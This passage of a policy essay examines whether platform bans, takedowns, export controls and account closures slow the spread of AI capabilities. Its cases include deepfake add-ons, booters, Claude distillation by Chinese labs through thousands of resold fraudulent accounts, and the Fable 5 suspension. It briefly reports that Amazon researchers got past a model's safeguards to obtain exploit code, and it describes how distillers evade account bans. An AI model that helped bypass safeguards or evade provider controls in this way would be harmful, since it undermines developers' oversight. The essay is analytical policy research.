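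The ban thus removed one hub, but another took its place. The new hub may be easier to identify than thousands of separate users, but it has less to lose. Civitai wanted to take card payments and attract investors, while the operators of a site that exists to preserve deleted models presumably care less about its reputation. Continued pressure on the most respectable hub may push users towards hubs that are immune to it.

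The ban must still have put off some curious people. An archive is useful only to those who know about it, and users lost Civitai's search page, its reviews and its way to make images without owning a powerful computer. They also lost the ability to offer payment there for work they wanted done. Most of these requests were for add-ons, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026). Nobody seems to have counted how many images people made before and after the ban, so its effect on the number of victims is unknown.

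The effect on victims is probably smaller than the effect on downloads, because most people on the message board asked others to make images for them, and a small group made most of those images. The busiest producer made 780 of the items. When one person with a copy can serve hundreds who have none, removing casual downloaders may hardly change how many images are made.

The other reason is that newer tools don't need these add-ons. An open-weight video model can animate a single photograph of anyone. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the images and videos showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of this difference arises because the best-known site in the earlier research allowed only celebrities. But hardly anyone would have published an add-on of a schoolmate on Civitai, so removing the published ones could not have protected that schoolmate.

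Delisting might work better against the largest language models. A 200-megabyte LoRA takes about 16 seconds to upload at 100 megabits per second. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes about 31 hours. Few hobbyists will keep uploading a file that large to strangers for long. But the groups that can run such a model have expensive computers and can probably wait 31 hours for a torrent.

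A platform must also recognise what it wants to remove. The deepfake add-ons usually carried the name of the person they depicted, and models whose safeguards have been removed are often labelled as such. A model that someone has quietly retrained to attack computer networks would look like any other programming model. If platforms began removing labelled models, publishers could stop labelling them.

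### The power of payment companies

Payment companies succeeded with Civitai because a website has few other ways to take money. In network theory terms, this lack of close substitutes makes them excellent hubs to act through, but it also makes their power worrying. They answer to their shareholders and partner banks, their rules are often vague, and a business they drop usually has nowhere to appeal.

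Such restrictions can easily affect lawful users too. In July 2025 the games shop itch.io hid all its adult games from search because of pressure from payment companies, although most of the makers had broken no law. Something similar could happen to security research. A program that breaks into a client's network with permission looks much like one that breaks in without it, and a bank with no reason to study the difference may refuse to process payments for either.

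Restricting deepfake add-ons probably did little harm to lawful users, though some lost models of themselves, of consenting actors, or for harmless parody. General restrictions on powerful models would affect far more people. They would be easier to defend if a legislature defined what platforms must remove and an independent body heard appeals. Platforms would then also not have to guess what their banks will tolerate.

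### Criminal networks that repair themselves

Police have far more experience than AI regulators of removing hubs from networks that adapt to the removal. Their experience with booters, services that flood a customer's chosen website with traffic until it stops working, is particularly relevant. Booters charge a few tens of dollars a month and take no skill to use, and their owners can move them to a new web address in minutes.

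In *Booting the booters* (2019), Ben Collier, Daniel Thomas and colleagues measured the results using five years of attack records. Taking down a single service reduced attacks only briefly. In December 2018 the FBI led an operation that combined arrests with takedowns of many services at once, and attacks fell by a third for at least ten weeks. When a popular hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised, attacks fell for 13 weeks. Closing the marketplace worked at least as well as closing many of the sellers, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to act through platforms.

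The next large operation began in December 2022. Anh Vu, Thomas and colleagues evaluated it in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) with records of attacks, visits to the seized sites and conversations among users. More than half of the sites that police seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day. They lost 80 to 90% of their visitors, but the number of attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40%, so many customers had presumably moved to other services. All the sites seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days, and that wave had little measurable effect. Overall, the reduction in attacks lasted about six weeks at most.

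Police might still think six weeks worth the effort, particularly if some owners give up and some teenagers never start. The researchers found signs that users had come to feel less safe and that a few operators had left the business. But the operation worked by repeatedly disturbing the market, so a regulator who wanted the same result with AI models would need to plan for repeated takedowns. Open-weight models would also be harder to disrupt because their users, unlike a booter's customers, can keep their own copies.

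Criminal organisations also replace people they lose. In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Paul Duijn, Victor Kashirin and Peter Sloot used Dutch police intelligence about cannabis growing to build a computer model of who worked with whom. They simulated removing people in different ways, for example by targeting the best-connected or those with particular roles. Unlike the simplest models of immunisation, theirs let the remaining members find replacements, often through people they already knew. The simulated networks were hard to break up, and some became more efficient after their best-connected members were removed.

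A grower who loses the middleman who introduced him to buyers has to look for another, and he may end up with more direct contacts than before. The simulations give no duration in months, but based on them Duijn and colleagues recommended intervening early, before a network has had time to organise itself. They also found that more efficient networks are more exposed, so repeated disruption can give the police new openings.

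### The hub that sold nuclear technology

Removing a hub does sometimes cause lasting damage. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea with designs and equipment for enriching uranium. In *Ringing in Proliferation* (2005), Alexander Montgomery argued that Khan's network was a hub with spokes, rather than the loose web of suppliers that many people feared had made the spread of nuclear weapons unstoppable. He examined the case mainly by comparing the buyers' progress with that of earlier nuclear programmes, and argued that they had not saved much time by using the network. They had parts and drawings but lacked the tacit knowledge to make everything work, so removing the hub would hurt them.

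Western governments intercepted a shipment to Libya from A. Q. Khan's nuclear supply network in October 2003, Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December, and Pakistan put Khan, the network's hub, under house arrest in early 2004. These actions permanently ended Khan's trade but did much less to stop customers who had already learned enough to continue. Iran kept its equipment and began enriching uranium in 2006.

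Nuclear buyers needed a supplier for years because centrifuges break and the buyers needed someone to explain the failures. In that respect, they were more like customers of a hosted AI model than people who download an open-weight one.

Even Khan's network left some files behind. Investigators found digital copies of weapon designs on computers belonging to a Swiss family who had worked for it. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but nobody could be certain that these were the only copies.

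### Two simulations that favour acting on a few

Two theoretical AI papers support focusing on well-connected participants. Neither is about how capabilities are copied, though they could easily be miscited as if they were.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Each developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them and works faster. The winner takes a large prize, which two developers share if they finish together. A developer that skips precautions may cause a disaster, in which case it loses everything.

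Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 50% risk of disaster, and the prize is worth 100 per round to a lone winner working at normal speed. The average winnings per round, leaving out the much smaller income that developers earn along the way, are:

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer takes precautions | 50 | 0 |
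| Developer skips them | 75 | 37.5 |

Each developer does better by skipping precautions, whatever its rival does. Yet two careful developers get 50 each, while two careless ones get only 37.5. At this speed, the simple version of the model predicts the same bad outcome whenever the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, speed is worth the risk even for the group, and above 78%, the risk is high enough that developers take precautions without regulation.

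In the simulations, developers tended to copy neighbours who were doing well. Carelessness prevailed throughout most of that range when every developer raced against every other, or against four neighbours on a grid. It was much less common on scale-free networks, where a few developers take part in many races.

Earlier research on cooperation suggests why. Careless hubs undermine their own success because their neighbours copy them. For example, a hub that skipped precautions while racing against 100 careful developers would earn 7,500 per round, so its neighbours would copy it and its income would fall to 3,750. A careful hub whose neighbours copied it would keep earning 5,000. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulators could influence the whole population by intervening with a minority of developers.

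This is a reasonable argument for persuading the leading laboratories to adopt good safety practices first, but it depends on other developers wanting to imitate them. Someone looking for a hacking tool won't imitate a developer that removed its model's ability to hack, and will go to a developer that didn't.

The second paper, Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, models misinformation. People pick up errors from AI systems and from one another, and developers then train new AI systems on what people have written, errors included. Three quantities matter most. The first, δ, is the share of errors that people catch or forget in each period. The second, μ, is the share of their information that comes from AI. The third, α, measures how much people and platforms magnify errors by repeating them. If nobody filters the AI's output, the two main equations of the model imply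 that errors eventually die out when

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ)α + μ] < 1

and grow when the left side is above 1. With δ at 0.2, μ at 0.5 and α at 1.4, the left side is 0.96, so errors slowly disappear. If α rises to 1.6, it is 1.04 and they multiply. The expression plays the same part as the reproduction number in an epidemic.

Filtering the AI's output can bring an unstable system back under control. Bos and Bosi argue that filtering should concentrate on the most central nodes, because a few participants account for much of the amplification in a network with a small core and a large periphery. If half of everyone's attention goes to ten sources, checking those ten covers as much of what people read as checking all the others. If every source were checked equally, most of the effort would go to sources with hardly any readers.

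The argument works for misinformation because people correct and forget errors, so the stock of misinformation can shrink when the supply is reduced. The parameter δ represents this correction and forgetting, and downloaded models have no equivalent process. If δ is zero and α is at least 1, the left side of the condition cannot fall below 1, however little of their information people get from AI.

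## Does cutting links between distant groups work?

Regulators who can't control the hubs can try to cut the links that join groups with little other contact. In AI, American officials worry most about links between the American companies with the strongest hosted models and their Chinese rivals. The capability gap between them is small. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, one of those rivals, estimated it was three to six months behind. A few surviving links might be enough to keep the capability gap small, as with the shortcuts in Watts and Strogatz's ring.

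Capabilities cross this divide mainly through four kinds of link:

| Link | What it carries | Who can cut it | What replaces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resold access | Use of a hosted model, without a copy | The provider | New accounts, other resellers, rival models |
| Distillation | Answers that another developer can train on | The provider | Other hosted models, open-weight models, data from people |
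| Chips and rented computing | The means to train and run models | Governments, through export licences | Smuggling, data centres in third countries, domestic chips, more efficient methods |
| Researchers who move | Know-how | Governments, through visas, and employers, through contracts | Published papers, people trained at home |

### Twenty thousand accounts, one link

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had made over 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The laboratories mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools. Attacks on computer networks require the same skills, though these aren't dangerous capabilities in themselves.

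Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories got access through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, some directly with Anthropic and others through cloud companies. It also served customers who were not involved in distillation.

Thousands of interchangeable accounts linked Anthropic to a Chinese laboratory, though a map of developers would show them as a single long-range link. Closing one account removed about 1/20,000 of the network's capacity, and only until the reseller opened another. By contrast, A. Q. Khan's nuclear customers had nobody to replace him.

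Suppose a reseller opens 2,000 accounts a day and the provider closes each one after ten days on average. The reseller then has 20,000 working accounts at any time. If the provider starts closing accounts after five days, the number falls to 10,000, but the reseller can restore it by opening 4,000 a day. No individual account affects the outcome, which depends on whether the provider or the reseller can speed up more cheaply.

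Targeting the people who run a reseller is more promising than targeting its accounts, since stopping them would shut thousands of accounts at once. But they may live beyond the reach of American police, and their customers can find another reseller. The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI reported in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that Chinese developers deliberately spread their requests across several providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

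A link of this kind can also give access to whatever the provider releases next. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The provider also has to stop every laboratory, or at least every one that would publish its model's weights. Suppose six laboratories try to distil a model and the provider has an independent 90% chance of stopping each. The chance of stopping all six is 53%. If one succeeds and releases an open-weight model, the others can get the capabilities by downloading it.

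### How much the answers helped

Babu, in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that the White House official Michael Kratsios later accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to build its model Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce replied in July, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the Americans had no evidence and were applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

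At least one American company, Thinking Machines, used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of training its model Inkling, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia points out that this was lawful, whereas training a rival model on answers from GPT or Claude is prohibited. A skill could therefore pass from an American hosted model to a Chinese open-weight model, and then to a second American developer that was not allowed to train on the first model's answers.

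Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who works on open models, doubted that distillation explained much of the Chinese laboratories' success. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For the other two laboratories, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) per exchange, which gives a large total of roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Lambert's own team had trained its model Olmo 3 on 20 billion tokens of data that a developer could build this way, and he thought ten times as many would be reasonable.

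But a large set of answers doesn't guarantee a good model. Researchers have often found that training a weaker model on a particular strong model's answers makes it worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. The best models now also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model must practise on its own attempts, so another model's answers can't replace that stage. Lambert concluded that distillation was useful to the Chinese laboratories but not crucial.

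The American agencies disagreed. In September they issued an advisory that named six companies, the three Anthropic had named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory lists many models and skills but includes no measurement of how much the distilled data improved anything. Some details also can't be right. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

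The timing of Kimi K3 supports Lambert's view, at least for that model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, withdrew it three days later and restored it on 1 July. When Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for less than three weeks in total. A developer could hardly have built a model of that size around Fable 5's answers in that time, though it could have used them to refine one that was nearly finished.

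### What happened after February

Closing accounts did not end the traffic. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a September report by Anthropic. Accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges from May through July, more than nine times the total for all three companies in the February accusation. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day. Better detection may explain some of this increase, but these numbers are hard to read as evidence that bans were working.

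Anthropic then changed what it sent through the accounts. All the parallel links begin at the provider, so making its answers less useful for training can weaken every link at once, including those it hasn't found. In October the company reported that new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99% less data. Some legitimate developers had to update their software, and the safeguards could block fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. This disruption is small compared with the benefit if the figures hold up, though a distiller who still gets 1 to 10% of the data can try to make up the difference with more requests or another company's model.

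The best evidence of an effect comes from China. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November but missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation. This source is anonymous and the only one, and someone close to a late project may prefer to blame foreigners rather than the company's own engineers. But Chinese officials had insisted that the country's developers didn't rely on distillation, so a source close to a Chinese developer had little reason to invent a dependence on it.

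Z.AI kept releasing models. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion weights.

Interconnected, a technology newsletter unrelated to Interconnects, predicts that the end of distillation would be a temporary setback for the laboratories that rely on it. It expects independent laboratories to suffer more than large technology companies, which can draw on data from their own products, such as ByteDance's videos. If this is right, cutting the link would affect the ranking among Chinese companies more than how far China is behind.

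### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June the American government tried a much blunter cut. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either version of its new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

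The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so an order to cut off foreigners led it to disable both models for everyone that day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that this was the first time a government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

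The government was reacting to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, but it named the models, so others could check the results.

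If these results are right, the order did not keep this capability from anyone, because substitutes already existed, including at least one Chinese model that no American order covered.

Mythos 5 was different. Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so those who lost access to it could not find an equal. But they were defenders Anthropic had already selected. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries had received an earlier version of Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, and that Japan was considering turning to OpenAI for help with its defences.

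The government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) interprets the reversal as proof that a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere. But the order also pressured Anthropic into changing its safeguards within three weeks, and officials may have lifted it because that was mainly what they wanted.

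### Did users go elsewhere?

Some evidence comes from OpenRouter, the reseller whose customers can switch easily between models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares each supplier's weekly share of the text that customers sent to models there:

| Supplier | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
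| Z.AI | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The table doesn't establish the analysis's conclusion that Z.AI took most of what Anthropic lost after the suspension. Anthropic lost 3.1 points and Z.AI gained 6.7, but Z.AI also released a new model, GLM-5.2, in the same week, and a good free model would have won customers anyway. MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same fortnight without any government order.

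The comparison also starts from an unusually good week for Anthropic, when customers were trying Fable 5. Total traffic on OpenRouter grew from about 24 trillion tokens in the first week of June to 32 trillion in the last, and Anthropic's traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion to 5.6 trillion. Customers used Anthropic's remaining models more during the suspension than they had used all its models before Fable 5 came out. Many people who lost access to Fable 5 probably went back to an older Claude model.

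So the suspension moved some users, but probably not many. It could hardly have moved more, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few businesses depended on it yet. A similar order against a model that companies had used for a year would be a better test.

Investors and foreign governments reacted more strongly. Shares in Z.AI rose by over 30% on the Monday after the order. The company had released GLM-5.2 with a promise that nobody could withdraw it, which is true of any published model. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, expected governments to look at non-US models until Washington explained how it would decide such cases, which it still hadn't done by October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished American framework that had become a licensing system in practice, and that left it unclear whether companies could share new models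 with foreign governments.

### Why export controls miss published weights

The June order could be enforced because customers used the models through services that Anthropic could switch off. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose this control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

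Part of the reason is legal, because American export rules generally don't apply to information that anyone can already obtain. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it excluded published weights. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025.

The exemption also reflects the practical difficulty of licensing a public download, which has no exporter who asks for permission and no recipient whom officials can refuse. The American government could require a licence before publication, but that wouldn't bind Moonshot or Alibaba. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would send the world's users to Chinese models without slowing China.

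The United States could instead try to keep Chinese weights out. Congress has so far restricted them only in the government's own purchases and devices, for example by ordering the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, thinks a ban on downloading might be unlawful. American courts protect some published code as speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether this protection covers weights. When officials floated broader restrictions after Kimi K3 came out, more than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against them.

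Sharma cites reports that the Chinese government was considering export controls on the weights of its laboratories' most advanced models by September 2026. Many leading open-weight models come from China, so if the government held back the most dangerous future ones, it could slow the spread of dangerous capabilities more than any American rule on open weights.

### Chips and rented computers

Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical, scarce and hard to make. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that controls on intangible goods such as software have historically been far less effective than controls on physical ones. Developers need many chips to train a large model, distil one or serve one to customers, although the chips themselves don't contain the model's capabilities.

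American restrictions on chips have caused shortages. In February, Z.AI appealed for help with a lack of computing power, according to Lv and Zhang's *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*. But chips still reach China through smugglers and third countries, and developers have learned to do more with fewer of them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) gives DeepSeek's models as an example and predicts that people will get around any single point of control.

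A Chinese company can also get around chip export controls by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia to train a model. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for access to large amounts of such computing. The Business Times also reported that data centres in Asia have since begun approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, which suggests that the rule has had some effect. The rule could delay Z.AI's next large model until 2027 or later.

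Anthropic and Lambert disagree about how chips and distillation are related. Anthropic argues that a developer needs advanced chips to distil on a large scale, so chip controls limit distillation too. Lambert points out that distillation also lets developers get around a shortage of chips, since the provider's computers produce the answers. Getting access to a forbidden hosted model is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

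Both arguments seem right about different stages of the work. A chip shortage makes a developer more eager for someone else's answers, but the developer still needs chips to train on them. This is a reason to restrict chips and answers together, because restricting only one gives developers more reason to use the other. It is also a reason to be cautious in interpreting the autumn of 2026, when both restrictions tightened within weeks of each other and their effects were hard to separate.

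### Researchers who change country

People carry know-how that chips and files don't, and two cases from weapons research show how much one person can take. A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company that helped design uranium centrifuges, then took what he had learned to Pakistan in 1975 and helped it build a bomb. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. American officials suspected him of being a communist, withdrew his security clearance and eventually let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the development of its missiles. Khan's case supports watching who leaves, but Qian's shows that treating foreign researchers as a danger can itself cause the transfer that officials fear.

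The available numbers on AI show where researchers come from and where they work, but not what they took with them when they moved. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite a count by the research group MacroPolo, which found that more than two-thirds of top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They add that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and argue that the June order locked most of these laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. That last claim is too strong, because many people born abroad have become American citizens. But the order would still have removed a large part of Anthropic's staff from work on its newest models, including people who were making them safer.

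Governments can refuse visas, and employers can make staff promise to keep secrets. But California, where most of the leading American AI laboratories are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. This protects workers, but it means companies must rely on pay and loyalty to keep know-how from leaving.

Stopping researchers from moving would also do less now than when one country had most of the expertise. In a sample of authors from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to a Carnegie Endowment analysis that EconoTimes cites. A laboratory in Beijing can hire most of the people it needs locally, but not someone who has worked on an American model that nobody else has matched. The case for restrictions is therefore strongest for a small number of people with very recent experience,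 and weak for AI researchers in general.

### Buying time or speeding up the substitute

Supporters argue that controls buy time, while critics answer that controls push the other side to build substitutes sooner. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite three models as responses to the June order, all of which appeared within days of it or soon afterwards: GLM-5.2; a model from the city government of Rio de Janeiro, built on Alibaba's Qwen; and one from the Japanese company Sakana, which advertised it as free of export-control risk.

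The advertising was certainly a response to the order, but the models were at most partly one, because a competitive model takes more than a few days to plan, train and test. Z.AI was going to release GLM-5.2 anyway, and the order gave it a better sales pitch. If controls speed up substitutes, the effect should appear later, in what governments and companies decide to build after seeing an American service disappear overnight.

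Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the gap between the two countries narrowed during three years of chip controls. The narrowing shows that the controls did not stop China from catching up, but it does not show that they helped China, because the gap might have closed faster without them. Anthropic adds that distillation hid some of the controls' effect by giving Chinese developers another way to catch up. This argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if anyone had measured how much distillation contributed to the narrowing.

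China's own policy is better evidence for the critics. After Washington allowed limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying it because officials wanted the orders to go to Chinese chipmakers, even though the H200 was better than anything the laboratories could get at home. A government that trusted its foreign supplier would have less reason to accept worse chips now for the sake of independence later. China wanted its own chip industry before the controls, but the controls made that goal more urgent.

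A control can therefore both delay the spread of a capability and speed up work on substitutes, because the two effects take different lengths of time. Customers of a hosted model can switch to another within a day, if another is good enough. A developer that loses a source of training data may need months to replace it, and a country that loses access to the best chips needs years. So an order like the one in June causes very little delay when rivals already offer the same capability. It could cause a longer delay for a capability like that of Mythos 5, but Anthropic was already keeping that model from the public. Chip controls delay rivals the longest, and they also provoke the largest effort to do without the supplier.

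Chatham House recommends restricting training computers, rented computing and the use of hosted models at the same time, because getting around all three restrictions is harder than getting around one. The United States had roughly this combination in place by late November 2026. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. It announced Kimi K3 in July, so a major successor in early 2027 would suggest that Moonshot had kept some of that computing or found a substitute faster than it expected.

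## How long does restriction delay the spread, and whom does the delay help?

A developer that keeps a model's weights private delays the spread of the model's capabilities until somebody releases an open-weight model that is just as good. To measure this delay, researchers take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and look up when a closed model first reached that score. Estimates range from about two to ten months, depending on which tests are used and when the comparison is made.

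Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at about three months, according to its *Open-weight models*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a range of four to eight months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag at less than a year.

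Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag for individual releases. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, and it will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Earlier releases show no clear trend: Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

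Raschka compared only publicly available models. Developers may have had equally good models in private for some time before release, so a capability can be older than these lags suggest.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found that open models lagged by four to six months on the public sets and eight to ten months on the private ones. Developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes the models look better than they are. Private tests are probably the better guide to dangerous capabilities, because an attacker's target won't resemble published test questions.

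A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much worse the open-weight models are. When progress is fast, even a short lag can leave a large difference in what people can do with the two kinds of model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones can, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, closed models would handle tasks about three times as long as open ones could.

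### Why hacking skills took longer to spread

When Kimi K3's weights came out in July 2026, it was about three months behind the leading models overall, but much further behind at attacking computers. It scored 32.2% overall in cyberattack tests by the British and American governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of the tests, which gives a model a software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack from it. By October, the best open-weight model at this kind of work was Z.AI's GLM-5.3, which scored about as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

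The lag also varies within cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test that the institute ran on GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. On 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

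Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If models can't retry, one that succeeds at each step 98% of the time has a 52% chance of completing 32 steps, while one that succeeds 95% of the time has a 19% chance. Real models can retry, so the difference is smaller. AISI could not tell whether the open-weight models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. It also considered the long tests weaker evidence, since it had fewer of them.

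Developers' priorities are another likely reason. Most customers want help with programming or office work, and a developer can catch up on those without trying to match a rival's best hacking tool. But programming and hacking overlap so much that a developer may catch up on hacking anyway, as Moonshot discovered while training K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot removed security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but this did not keep the model far behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June, so the open-weight equivalent arrived about five months later. AISI concluded that open-weight models' lag in cyber skills was still broadly the four to seven months it had measured in July,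 down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The level of skill had risen, however, because the closed models of spring 2026 had made unusually large jumps and the open-weight models had now followed.

Nothing comparable exists for biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities, so someone planning defences against engineered pathogens can't assume they have five months or more.

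### Cheaper computing helps the leaders too

As chips and training methods improve, reaching any given level of AI capability costs less each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) separates two effects of this trend. More developers can afford the old level (the access effect), and every developer gets more from the same budget (the performance effect). The richest developers can therefore move on to a level that nobody had reached before, so poorer developers don't necessarily close the gap.

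Suppose the cost of a given level falls by a factor of ten each year, and a leading developer spends 100 times as much on training as a follower. Two years after the leader reaches a level, it costs the follower a hundredth as much, which the follower can afford. By then the leader is two years further on. In general the follower's delay is

delay in years = log(ratio of budgets) / log(yearly fall in cost)

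if both budgets stay the same and both developers use equally good methods. If the cost fell by a factor of only three each year, the delay would be 4.2 years. Faster improvement in efficiency therefore shortens the delay but doesn't remove it.

Open-weight developers have done better than this simple formula suggests. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150. It used an estimated eleventh of GPT-5's training computation, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Part of the saving probably came from knowing what had worked for other developers, and perhaps some came from training on other models' answers.

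Running a model also gets cheaper, so more people can afford to use it. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated company network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at advertised prices. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could make 71 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

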